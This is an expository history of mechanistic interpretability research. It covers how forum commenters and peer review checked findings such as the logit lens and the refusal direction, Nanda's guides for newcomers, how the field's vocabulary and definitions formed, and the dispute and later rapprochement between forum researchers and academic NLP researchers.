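| Logit lens | Biased, and fails on BLOOM and OPT | Belrose and colleagues | Over two years |
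| Refusal direction | Missing related work | Commenters | One day |
| Refusal direction | Families of directions, not one | Wollschläger and colleagues | Ten months |
| Probing with autoencoders | First results too favourable | The same researchers | A few months |

Commenters quickly catch faults that an expert can see by reading. Gurkenglas needed only to know a property of KL divergence, and the critics of the refusal post needed only to know Zou's paper. The logit lens post, the refusal post and the 2023 autoencoder preprint all omitted related work, and readers pointed this out each time. By the time they did so for the logit lens, many people had already credited the post alone.

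Comments are much worse at showing whether a result holds for other models, because someone has to run the experiment. Readers sometimes do so within days, as one did with the altered Llama 3, but a quick test can mislead. Other readers might have taken that result as reassurance if the tester had not warned about compression.

Replication fills this gap when a finding attracts enough interest. Researchers tested the logit lens and the refusal direction on dozens of models because both were easy to apply and useful in other projects, and they found the methods' limits while trying to use or improve them. A result that nobody wants to build on is not tested this way. A replicator may also test the wrong thing. In the beginner's experiment with the Jacobian lens, for example, failure on GPT-2 is very weak evidence against Anthropic's claim about much larger models.

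Open code mainly helps readers catch mistakes in how an experiment was carried out. Anyone can rerun Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's notebook and get the same plots, and nostalgebraist settled an argument by quoting OpenAI's source files. But rerunning a notebook on the same model and prompts repeats any bad choice its author made. Every plot of GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's notebook could be correct while the method failed on BLOOM. Code can also develop problems when the software it depends on changes. Changes to Hugging Face's software affected the logit lens notebook, and a reader had to post a link to the problem. When a reader struggled to reproduce the refusal result on Llama 3, Arditi had to supply settings from the team's own runs.

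### Comparison with peer review

A conference assigns reviewers to every paper it considers, but on a forum most of the scrutiny goes to posts that are already popular or written by well-known people. The refusal post had 87 comments partly because Nanda was a co-author and partly because it touched on a commercial controversy. A careful post by an unknown author may get no comments, which could mean that readers found no errors or that nobody looked.

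Reviewers can also withhold acceptance until an author adds a comparison, while a commenter can only ask for one. In the refusal thread, the team cooperated and added the capability tests because it was already aiming for a conference. The prospect of peer review may have improved the paper before any reviewer saw it, and the forum discussion gave the team practice for that review.

But peer review missed things too. NeurIPS accepted the refusal paper with "a single direction" in its title, and researchers with new methods later found evidence that this was too simple. Reviewers read a submission over a few weeks and rarely rerun its experiments, so they can't reasonably be expected to find what took others ten months. A normal conference would not have published the DeepMind post as written. The team did not consider the work a good fit for a paper, and without the forum other groups might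 have spent months repeating the same disappointing test.

Arguments on the forum also stay public, whereas most journals keep referees' reports confidential. Anyone can read the dispute over Zou's paper, see which changes the team made and judge who was right. But the record is imperfect, because people can edit their posts and comments after others have replied, as happened in that thread.

Anthropic tried something in between for its 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness the paper draws on, exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in late May and early June. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they explain that the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries, and they mark the passages that discuss findings made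 after their first draft. Readers therefore know which experts assessed the work, can read the assessment, and have evidence that it had an effect. Unlike a journal's reviewers, Dehaene and Naccache could not stop publication.

No published study appears to have measured how often interpretability findings from forum posts replicate, how many later pass peer review, or how many errors commenters miss. The four cases cannot be used to estimate those rates, because they are among the best-known findings and so among the most heavily checked. To estimate them, researchers could pick posts at random from a given year, including those with no comments, rerun their code, and repeat the main experiment on a second model. They could then compare the errors they found with those readers had already pointed out. Doing the same for a matching sample of workshop and conference papers would show whether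 peer review catches errors more reliably.

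## How newcomers learned a common vocabulary and common working habits

Gurkenglas could correct the logit lens post in a short comment because both writers knew the same mathematics. Many newcomers did not know interpretability's terms, which researchers had introduced in separate papers and seldom explained again. From late 2022, newcomers could learn these terms from a few free guides, most of them by Neel Nanda. He wrote his after leaving Anthropic and before joining Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Daniel Filan mentioned the move when introducing him on AXRP in February 2023.

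### The guides

Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) to be a "canonical source" for the field's concepts. It covers features and circuits, the necessary linear algebra, the parts of a transformer and the techniques for studying one. He expected some people to look up single terms and others to read from the beginning. In many entries he gives his opinion of a method and warns where it can mislead, and he often links to TransformerLens code. A beginner could get a technique's name, the reasons for using it and a working example from one author.

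In a companion post, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda told beginners what to learn and when to move on:

| Subject | Move on when you can | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Train a small network to recognise handwritten digits | 10–40 hours |
| Transformers | Write GPT-2 from a template without copying code | 10–20 hours |
| Tools | Understand 80% of the solutions in a TransformerLens tutorial | 10–20 hours |
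| Concepts | Follow the gist of most of the glossary | 5–20 hours |

Nanda's time estimates for the whole course add up to between 35 and 100 hours, though he said he was extremely uncertain about them. He had left them out of the post because people who needed longer might feel bad, and gave them only when a reader asked.

Callum McDougall wrote many of the coding exercises, and Nanda described the fundamentals section of his post as largely an annotated guide to them. McDougall's tutorials are now part of ARENA's course. Nanda still recommended them in a 2025 guide for newcomers, but advised people to choose ruthlessly because there were so many. Apart Research's hackathon starter code was a faster introduction for people with only a weekend.

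Beginners also needed a research question. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda sorted problems into nine categories, from tiny language models to image recognition, and graded them from A to D by difficulty. He thought a beginner with some preparation could do an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could occupy an intern for two or three months. D problems were ambitious but only roughly worked out. He also gave a talk, *concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he described as partly an ad for the series.

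Jay Bailey then collected the problems in a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, with feedback from the open-source Slack. Bailey wanted to help people find problems quickly, avoid duplicating work and meet collaborators. An online version has columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help.

Newcomers had few alternatives to these guides. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves wrote that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists. They cited seven, including three by Nanda and three with Olah as first author.

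### How two terms became standard

Before "residual stream" became the usual name for a transformer's running total, engineers had another description of the same arithmetic. They said that each layer has a skip connection, which carries the layer's input past it, so that layer n passes on

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

where fₙ is the layer's own calculation. Replacing xₙ₋₁ with the same expression for the layer below, and continuing down to the input x₀, gives

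xₙ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

The two equations describe the same network, but the skip-connection version emphasizes what one layer passes to the next, while the sum looks more like a shared memory, where layer 20 can read something that layer 3 wrote. Nanda preferred the sum because later layers often use information that the layer immediately after its source does not use.

Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues were using the term "residual stream" by December 2021. A year later, Nanda's glossary called it the "central object" of a transformer. He also explained d_model, a TransformerLens setting, as the width of the residual stream. Other software calls the same number the embedding size or hidden size, and neither name suggests a shared memory. By 2023 and 2024, Cunningham's and Arditi's teams were using "residual stream" as an ordinary technical term.

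Accounts differ on the origin of "activation patching." According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Vig et al. and Geiger et al. first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda's glossary instead credits the 2022 paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. ROME's developers called their version causal tracing, which mainly involved running the same prompt twice and, in one run, adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject.

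Nanda distinguished adding random noise from copying activations between two meaningful prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Both prompts mention a famous landmark, so a change in the answer must come from something more specific. Random noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark, and may produce activations the model never normally has. But matching prompts take more effort to find. Nanda admitted that people often used the names of the two methods interchangeably.

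Miller and Neo used activation patching at the January 2023 hackathon, and Nanda reviewed their work. Although Nanda did not invent the technique and gave his readers the wrong origin for it, he defined it for beginners, supplied code for it and judged projects that used it. In his 2025 guide he put it first in a list of essential techniques. His influence is therefore easier to see here than with the term "residual stream", which Anthropic's papers might have spread anyway.

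Researchers who used the same word did not always define it the same way. Nanda called "circuit" a poorly defined term. He usually meant the weights that compute one set of features from another, while researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, meant a set of components and the connections between them. Researchers also used "feature" both for a concept that a model represents and for a unit of a sparse autoencoder. By 2025 Nanda was calling the units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts.

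### What "mechanistic" first meant

Chris Olah's team first used "mechanistic" publicly in the Circuits thread in 2020, when they set out to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". In their simplest form, the saliency maps with which Olah contrasted this work give each pixel i of an image the score

Sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

where y is the network's score for an answer such as "cat" and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. Pixels where a tiny change would strongly affect the answer get high scores. The map may show that the ears mattered, but it does not explain how the network recognises an ear.

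The contrast made sense in 2020 because machine learning research was mostly about images. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at that year's ICML conference cited the main computer vision conference as cited any conference on language processing. Language model researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods. They were already examining attention, individual neurons and internal representations, and some had written of "mechanisms" before Olah coined the term. When his colleagues moved to language models in 2021, the term no longer clearly distinguished their work from other research in the field.

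### Four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper on induction heads qualifies because it explains how attention heads continue a repeated pattern, whereas Clark and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT found only a correlation between attention and grammar.

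Clark's study meets the broad technical definition, which covers any research that describes a model's internals. Simonyan and colleagues' 2014 saliency maps do not meet it, because they relate the input to the output without describing what happens in between.

In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means research from the community that grew up around AI safety and the Circuits thread, which plausibly includes the logit lens post on LessWrong. This sense excludes a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues because they came from academic language research, even though they ran causal tests of how attention heads handle grammar. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, including the saliency maps that Olah wanted to distinguish from his own work. It excludes papers such as OpenAI's on GPT-3, which presents a model without trying to explain how it works.

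| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit lens, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voita and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saliency maps, 2014 | No | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | No | No | No | No |

Some researchers have proposed a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this would exclude induction heads, because a full explanation must also cover how the model recognises the repetition and how it turns what it finds into a prediction. Nanda's glossary, however, gives induction heads as an example of an "end-to-end" circuit. Readers who agree about an experiment's results could therefore still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

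### From reverse engineering to any use of internals

Nanda's glossary starts with a technical definition of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network from its weights into algorithms that people can understand. He found it harder to say how the field differed from other research that looked inside models. He wrote that it "mostly feels distinct to me" in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people cared about, and warned that he was biased.

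This was probably an honest description of a young community, but it was a poor way to sort papers. Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic but the ROME paper, which he thought had introduced it, as non-mechanistic. The academic Jacob Andreas later suggested that the label was mainly "a distinction of the authors' social network".

In July 2024, Nanda still described the field as reverse engineering and compared it to working out what a compiled computer program does (*Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). By September 2025 he had adopted a much broader working definition, under which work counts if the researcher is trying to understand a model and uses its weights or activations.

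| | Uses the model's internals | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Aims to understand the model | Mechanistic interpretability | Black-box interpretability |
| Has another aim, such as control | "Model internals" work, such as steering a model by adding a vector | Most machine learning |

Nanda changed the definition because he now thought the dream of completely reverse engineering a model was "basically doomed". Models seemed to have some understandable structure behind important actions, along with a very long tail of minor rules of thumb that nobody could list in full. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explained that his team had moved to problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped.

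Sharkey, Nanda and colleagues had given a more demanding definition in January 2025. They described the field as an attempt to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, and as one of three threads in interpretability research. Their definition specifies what researchers should explain, while Nanda's later one mainly specifies where they should look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter still. They require explanations of the model itself that refer to things actually in it, trace causes step by step and could turn out to be false.

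Whether the linear probes that DeepMind tested for detecting harmful requests count as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. They fit the broad technical sense because they read activations. They fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test because they detect intent without explaining how the model represents or uses it. They should arguably fail Nanda's test too, because their purpose is monitoring, yet he lists linear probes among the field's essential techniques and practical successes.

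### What the ambiguity costs

A reader who sees "mechanistic" in a title cannot tell whether the paper tests causes, describes activations or comes from a particular group of people. Someone who searches only for that term will also miss older studies like Voita's. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which makes newcomers more likely to miss earlier work and contributes to academics' complaint that they rediscover it.

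Funders face a similar problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. This encourages researchers to adopt the label even if their methods haven't changed. A grant could then pay for circuit analysis, for a classifier or for linguistic research that would have happened anyway.

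The field's ambiguous definition also affects claims about its growth. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, described the field as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. This is plausible for the community around the Circuits thread, but it can't be true of everyone who studied the inside of models, since academics had been holding a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. If some of the hundreds are established academics who renamed their work, part of the growth is relabelling. Measuring that part would require a fixed definition and a count of the same kind of researcher at the start and end of the five years.

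### Working habits

The guides and venues taught newcomers both vocabulary and working habits. The advice is easy to document, but it is harder to find out how many people followed it.

| Habit | Advice to newcomers | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Short projects | Do several projects of one to five days each | Strong for hackathons |
| Early coding | Spend at least a third of learning time on code | Mostly asserted |
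| Small models | Begin with GPT-2 or something smaller | Strong in early projects |
| Shared notebooks | Publish code that others can run | Several known cases, no count |
| Stated confidence | Be honest about limitations | Clear in Nanda's writing, unmeasured elsewhere |
| Negative results | Prefer a careful failure to a weak success | A few prominent posts |

Nanda's 2025 guide sets a faster pace than an academic apprenticeship. He advises people to spend no more than a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects. After that they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project at the end of each unless it looks really promising. The hackathon reports are good evidence that people completed very short projects, but the two winning entries of November 2022 that became papers needed months of further work.

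Advocates of coding early argue that small experiments give quick answers. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes and switching approaches after two hours without learning anything. He thinks academics in particular lose months by reading too many papers first. No one appears to have compared newcomers who coded early with those who read first. People who like to experiment may also be more likely to choose this field, so the habits of successful researchers would not show that the advice caused their success.

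Small models suited people without much money. In 2022 Nanda advised that models up to the second-smallest GPT-2 ran easily in a free online notebook, and that anything much above six or seven billion weights was not worth the trouble for a beginner. Foote's and Cunningham's teams worked with small models. Results from small models may not carry over to other models, as researchers found when they tried the logit lens outside the GPT-2 family. By 2025 Nanda was recommending newer and often larger open models.

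Notebooks made it easier for beginners to start from someone else's working experiment. Apart Research supplied them at hackathons, and nostalgebraist, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn published their own. In 2025, Nanda advised researchers to test their code on a fresh machine. These cases are well documented, but they do not establish what share of projects had usable code.

Nanda taught people, mainly by example, to state how confident they were. In the glossary he called one hypothesis about circuits "probably false" and said it was "extremely unclear" whether some results from toy models applied to real ones. He also told newcomers to be most suspicious of exciting results, reasoning that most true results are dull while a fair number of false ones are exciting.

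Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 initial results are true and 80 are false. If 10% of the true results and 30% of the false ones look exciting, there are 2 exciting true results and 24 exciting false ones. The chance that an exciting result is false is then

24 / (24 + 2) ≈ 92%

compared with 80% for results in general. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever false results are more likely to look exciting than true ones. It does not follow that people in the field apply this suspicion to their own work, and that would be hard to measure from published papers.

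Publishing negative results is the least clearly established of these habits. In one of his posts on open problems, Nanda praised a write-up of a failed attempt to visualise what language model neurons respond to, and wished that people would publish such results more often. DeepMind's 2025 post on sparse autoencoders and the parallel study of probing are strong later examples, but both came from experienced researchers with an audience. A beginner who abandons a project after a week, as the guides advise, may have little reason to write it up, and nobody knows how many failures went unpublished.

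### Fads

In the same 2025 guide, Nanda warned that interpretability goes through fads. A topic becomes very popular for a year or so, researchers make some progress and find many limitations, and the field moves on. Newcomers who learn from older papers may not notice the shift.

Nanda gave three examples. The first was interpreting toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, including his own work on modular addition. He thought researchers had already established that such models were sometimes interpretable, and doubted that further studies of them would reveal much about real models. The second was finding the circuit for a task by intervening on attention heads and layers. Researchers had shown that this was possible, but often had no useful next step after finding a circuit. The third was making small improvements to sparse autoencoders or applying them to another task, which he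 described as a fad nearing its end.

Two of these had been categories in his list of open problems, "Interpreting Algorithmic Problems" and "Looking for Circuits in the Wild". In July 2024 he added a note that the list was out of date, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders, then one of the areas that interested him most. Fourteen months later he warned people about incremental work on them. A beginner who took either piece of advice a year late would have started on a topic as it was losing favour.

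A few widely read guides could easily create such fads. Beginners lack the experience to choose a good question, so the guides sensibly tell them to borrow one. If hundreds of people borrow from the same list and use the same library, many will work on similar questions at the same time. Their early results make the topic look active, which attracts others, while the list stays the same. Chatbots could strengthen the effect, because Nanda advises newcomers to use them as tutors and provides a default file of background material to load into them. Even people who never read his guides closely may therefore learn from the same texts.

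The evidence for this is mixed. The later fads overlap with the list, which fits the explanation, but Nanda may have listed topics that were already becoming popular. Sparse autoencoders were not on the list, so the enthusiasm for them had another cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of it to Anthropic's promising results in 2023 and note that the company's work often sets the community's agenda.

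Having many newcomers work on the same topics also has a benefit. The first replication Nanda suggests in his 2025 guide is the refusal direction, and repeating a known result on a new model is a check that forum posts often lack. He does not mind if beginners' practice projects follow a fad, because the purpose of those projects is to learn. Effort is wasted when people spend months on a topic that others have exhausted. He and his co-authors tried to avoid this in a newer list of problems about tracing how a model's features affect one another. He also told readers to treat his recommendations as nudges rather than instructions.

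Researchers could test how much the guides influenced the field by comparing how often papers addressed each of Nanda's nine categories before and after he published the list. Bailey's table already records which problems people chose. If the listed topics grew much faster than similar topics he left out, that would be reasonable evidence that the list itself attracted people to them.

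## The dispute with academic interpretability researchers

Many popular guides leave out about five years of research on language models by university specialists in natural language processing (NLP). Starting in 2023, several of these academics complained publicly that mechanistic interpretability researchers were rediscovering their results.

### The older field

Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that by 2016 NLP researchers were publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar. Most of these networks were recurrent, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Interest grew quickly once transformers began to get the top scores on standard language tests, because people wanted to know how they did it.

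The field's main tool was the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher might train a probe to tell nouns from verbs using only those activations. If it succeeds on new text, the activations contain that information. Google DeepMind's team later trained probes to detect harmful requests.

Academics soon learned how easily this test misleads. Many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from those of a trained model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and compared the results:

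selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A probe can do well on the random task only by memorising which word has which label. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, while a small probe scores 95% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, compared with 25 for the small one. The small probe's result is therefore better evidence that the model itself distinguishes nouns from verbs.

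Other academics studied attention weights or individual neurons. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's decisions, and Wiegreffe co-wrote a partial rebuttal. Critics of work on single neurons doubted that anyone could explain a large model by explaining each of its parts.

Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience until the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, added an interpretability track to its annual meeting.

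### How the groups missed each other

Academics look for new work in conference proceedings and preprints, so until mid-2023 many missed what the newer group shared on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest the newer researchers may have mistaken the academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

Even a careful literature search would have missed much of this work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Yet a single workshop that July accepted 93 papers on mechanistic interpretability (ICML, 2024). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that the databases leave out blogs and forums, and that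 some researchers do related work without using the term.

The newer group had less excuse for missing the academics' work, since ACL publishes its proceedings online for free. But a beginner who searched using the forum's vocabulary might find nothing, because academics had called probes "diagnostic classifiers" and a form of activation patching "interchange interventions".

### What the academics objected to

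| Method or lesson | Earlier academic work | Later appearance in mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Nanda's 2022 glossary credits a 2022 paper |
| Reading predictions from middle layers | A paper on BERT, 2020 | The logit lens, a few months later |
| Sparse features | Sparse word representations, from 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, 2022–23 |
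| Checking against random representations | Probing studies, 2018–19 | Autoencoders on random transformers, 2025 |

Activation patching is the clearest case of misplaced credit. Nanda credited it to the 2022 paper on the ROME editing method, but Geiger and colleagues had already presented their 2020 study at BlackboxNLP, the academics' own workshop. The ROME paper was also partly academic work, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, was one of its authors. Nanda therefore got the date and the people wrong, but he did not claim the technique for his own community.

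A more general complaint was that people kept reinventing probing. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". This was a problem mainly because people did not reinvent the method's controls too. Academics knew by 2019 that a method might find structure in random representations. The 2025 study in which autoencoders got similar quality scores on trained and random transformers raised the same problem for a newer tool.

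In 2023, Belinkov criticized a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations. He called the work important but wrote that it ignored about five years of research on the subject, including direct precedents and better baselines. The following April, Zou objected that the refusal post had not cited what appears to be the same paper.

This case also shows how hard it is to separate the two groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Belinkov's criticism as an example of the clash between academics and the mechanistic community, but the organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop listed Zou's method among the "non-mechanistic baselines" that mechanistic work should try to beat.

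Some of the criticism came from people who posted on the forums. Stephen Casper, who had set two public puzzles for interpretability researchers, wrote as scasper that the AI safety community's work on superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He was replying to a post that defended describing old ideas in new terms. Casper agreed that new descriptions can be productive, but did not think they made up for redundant work done in isolation. He also thought researchers had spent too much effort on toy problems because they had misunderstood what mechanistic interpretability required.

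These complaints show that rediscovery happened, but not how often. Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples are mostly tweets, and people rarely tweet about papers that cite earlier work properly. Some critics also qualified their complaints. Yoav Artzi, for example, pointed out that one finding resembled an example from a 2014 paper, but added that current models probably did the task much better.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers did not only rediscover earlier results. Academics had already described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the 2022 work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this work excited academics.

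### The replies

One reply was that academic venues made submission difficult for people who shared results early. ACL barred authors from posting or publicising a preprint under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision, to keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper. A researcher who had just posted a result on LessWrong might have had to wait for a later deadline, and one with new work to submit might have had to keep quiet about it for months. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this discouraged submissions. ACL has since dropped the rule.

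Academic conferences also required a different style of writing. In 2023 Nanda said he was revising his work on how a small network learns modular addition "to better fit academic interests and language". He described this as a lot of effort, but hoped it would make academics more aware of the field. ICLR accepted the paper that year.

The charge that academics were unwelcoming is weaker for BlackboxNLP. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP conferences and workshops, even if they disagreed with other approaches. At BlackboxNLP's 2023 panel, Nanda conceded that these researchers' move towards peer review had not extended to specialist NLP venues.

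Defenders of the newer group can also point to the people and money it attracted. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was the subject that most excited researchers who had not yet started a doctorate. Charities gave grants, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals.

The new name may have helped win over sceptics. Olah recalled that a senior colleague at Google, disillusioned by saliency maps, had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a term that would persuade such people to look again. Academics who had never relied on saliency maps had less need of a new name, but these sceptics might have dismissed another paper on "interpretability" without reading it.

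Although their examples reflect the academics' grievances, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity. They also warn that some of the field's funding could disappear if people worried about AI risk, some of whom already question interpretability, lose faith in it. They argue that the two groups should build closer ties while both are still working on the same problems.

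### From forum posts to workshops

The two groups began to meet regularly in 2023. BlackboxNLP's panel that year discussed the division between them, and in July 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The forum announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), describes it as the "first academic" workshop on the subject and a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. It was the first academic workshop with that name, but BlackboxNLP had been covering many of the same topics for six years.

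The ICML organisers admitted that industry and academia were working in "relatively disparate circles", with slightly different terms and notation. Saphra sat on the panel, and Geiger was both a panellist and an organiser. In the call for papers, the organisers addressed several of the academics' complaints, citing Vig's 2020 work on patching and asking whether mechanistic methods could beat linear probes or further training in a fair comparison. They also cited both papers that had started at Apart's November 2022 hackathon, Foote's on neuron graphs and Hoelscher-Obermaier's on the side effects of editing.

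Submitting to the workshop was harder than posting on a forum. Papers went through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know one another's names. Anyone without an institutional email address could wait up to two weeks for an account on the submission site. Submissions were open for only 17 days, so an independent researcher who heard about the workshop in the last week of that period might have missed the deadline.

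The mechanistic community was also visible at BlackboxNLP in November 2024. The workshop included mechanistic interpretability among its topics (BlackboxNLP, 2024), and Nanda co-wrote three of the 35 full papers. The organisers put Saphra and Wiegreffe's history in the same half-hour session as Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders from Nanda's team. The end of ACL's preprint rule may have made such submissions easier, but three papers are too few to show that it did.

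The New England Mechanistic Interpretability meeting (NEMI) began in the same year. David Bau of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT were among its senior organisers. According to NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024), authors could submit an abstract of up to 500 words about unfinished or already published work. For the second meeting, in August 2025, the organisers allowed three days between the submission deadline and the decisions, which left reviewers little time to check submissions. NEMI (2025) listed Andreas, who had joked about the reinvention of probing, on its senior programme committee. Alice Rigg, who had led the Discord reading group, presented work on planning in language models.

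Some of the people who had met through informal venues were by then running academic events. NeurIPS lists 12 organisers for the workshop it hosted in December 2025. They included Nanda and Wiegreffe, as well as Arditi, who had first posted the refusal result on the forums, and Heimersheim, who had worked on Casper's puzzles during a hackathon. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, that more than 600 people attended the December workshop.

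ICML accepted that proposal for July 2026. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 (18%). The workshop's organisers wanted to encourage debate between pragmatic researchers, who look for immediate uses, and ambitious ones, who still hope for a deep understanding of how models work. This disagreement does not follow the old division between academics and forum researchers.

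| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP, 2023 | 66 | 29 full papers, 17 abstracts | Not reported |
| ICML workshop, July 2024 | Not reported | 93 papers | Not reported |
| BlackboxNLP, November 2024 | 91 | 35 full papers, 18 abstracts | Not reported |
| BlackboxNLP, 2025 | Not reported | 28 full papers | Not reported |
| NeurIPS workshop, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | More than 600 |
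| NEMI, August 2026 | More than 100 | Not reported | Nearly 300 |

The 2023 figures come from BlackboxNLP (2023), the 2025 figures from BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, and those for NEMI from Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). BlackboxNLP's submissions rose by 38% between 2023 and 2024, while its acceptance rate, including abstracts, fell from 70% to 58%. Its number of full papers fell in 2025, but without the number of submissions it is unclear whether interest had dropped or the organisers had become stricter.

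The table also mixes different kinds of publication. BlackboxNLP publishes its full papers in permanent proceedings, whereas the ICML and NeurIPS workshops are non-archival, so authors can present a paper there and publish it elsewhere later. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work at any stage, including papers already accepted to ICML's main conference. The same study can therefore appear at several meetings, so adding up the accepted papers would overstate the amount of research.

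### How Nanda advises newcomers to publish

In his 2025 guide for newcomers, Nanda encouraged people to turn good blog posts into preprints, which he thought took little extra work. He also recommended submitting to workshops, which have a much lower bar for acceptance than main conferences. He thought people generally overestimate how good a paper has to be for either. A first-time author may still need an established researcher to endorse the paper before posting it on the main preprint site.

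Nanda was less enthusiastic about conference papers. They take more effort, and a beginner usually needs a collaborator who knows the academic conventions. He also considered reviewers' decisions noisy, citing an experiment in which a second NeurIPS committee would have rejected half of the papers the first had highlighted. He wrote that conference papers can help people who need credentials, but that mechanistic interpretability "cares less about peer review than most academic subfields".

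In the guide, Nanda also responded to the complaint about rediscovery by telling readers to check whether someone had already done their project. He said that language models that can search the literature left them with much less excuse for not checking. These searches should help with missing citations when the model recognises the same idea under another name. But a beginner who searches only to confirm that an idea is new may still miss the older papers' lessons about controls.

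### Whether the groups now use each other's work

The two groups' methods have become more alike. In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, describes probes and other NLP methods as tools that can complement mechanistic analysis and sometimes replace it.

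Academics have also adopted the newer group's questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested methods for finding circuits and locating where a model represents particular variables. The competition used an existing benchmark, so researchers from either background could compare their methods on the same tasks.

Citations would be better evidence that researchers read each other's papers, but no published study appears to have tested whether the groups now cite each other more. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted publications, not the citations between them. They conclude that the clash eventually led to a productive exchange, but their account draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe's, so it adds little independent evidence.

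A citation study could start with the papers that one group published in a given year and calculate

R = (share of their interpretability citations that go to the other group) / (the other group's share of earlier interpretability papers)

R would be 1 if authors cited both groups in proportion to their output, and close to 0 if they ignored the other group. For instance, if academics had written 60% of the earlier papers but received only 15% of the newer group's citations, R would be 0.25. Calculating R for each group's citations of the other, for each year from 2021 to 2026, would show whether the groups had become more likely to cite each other and which had changed more.

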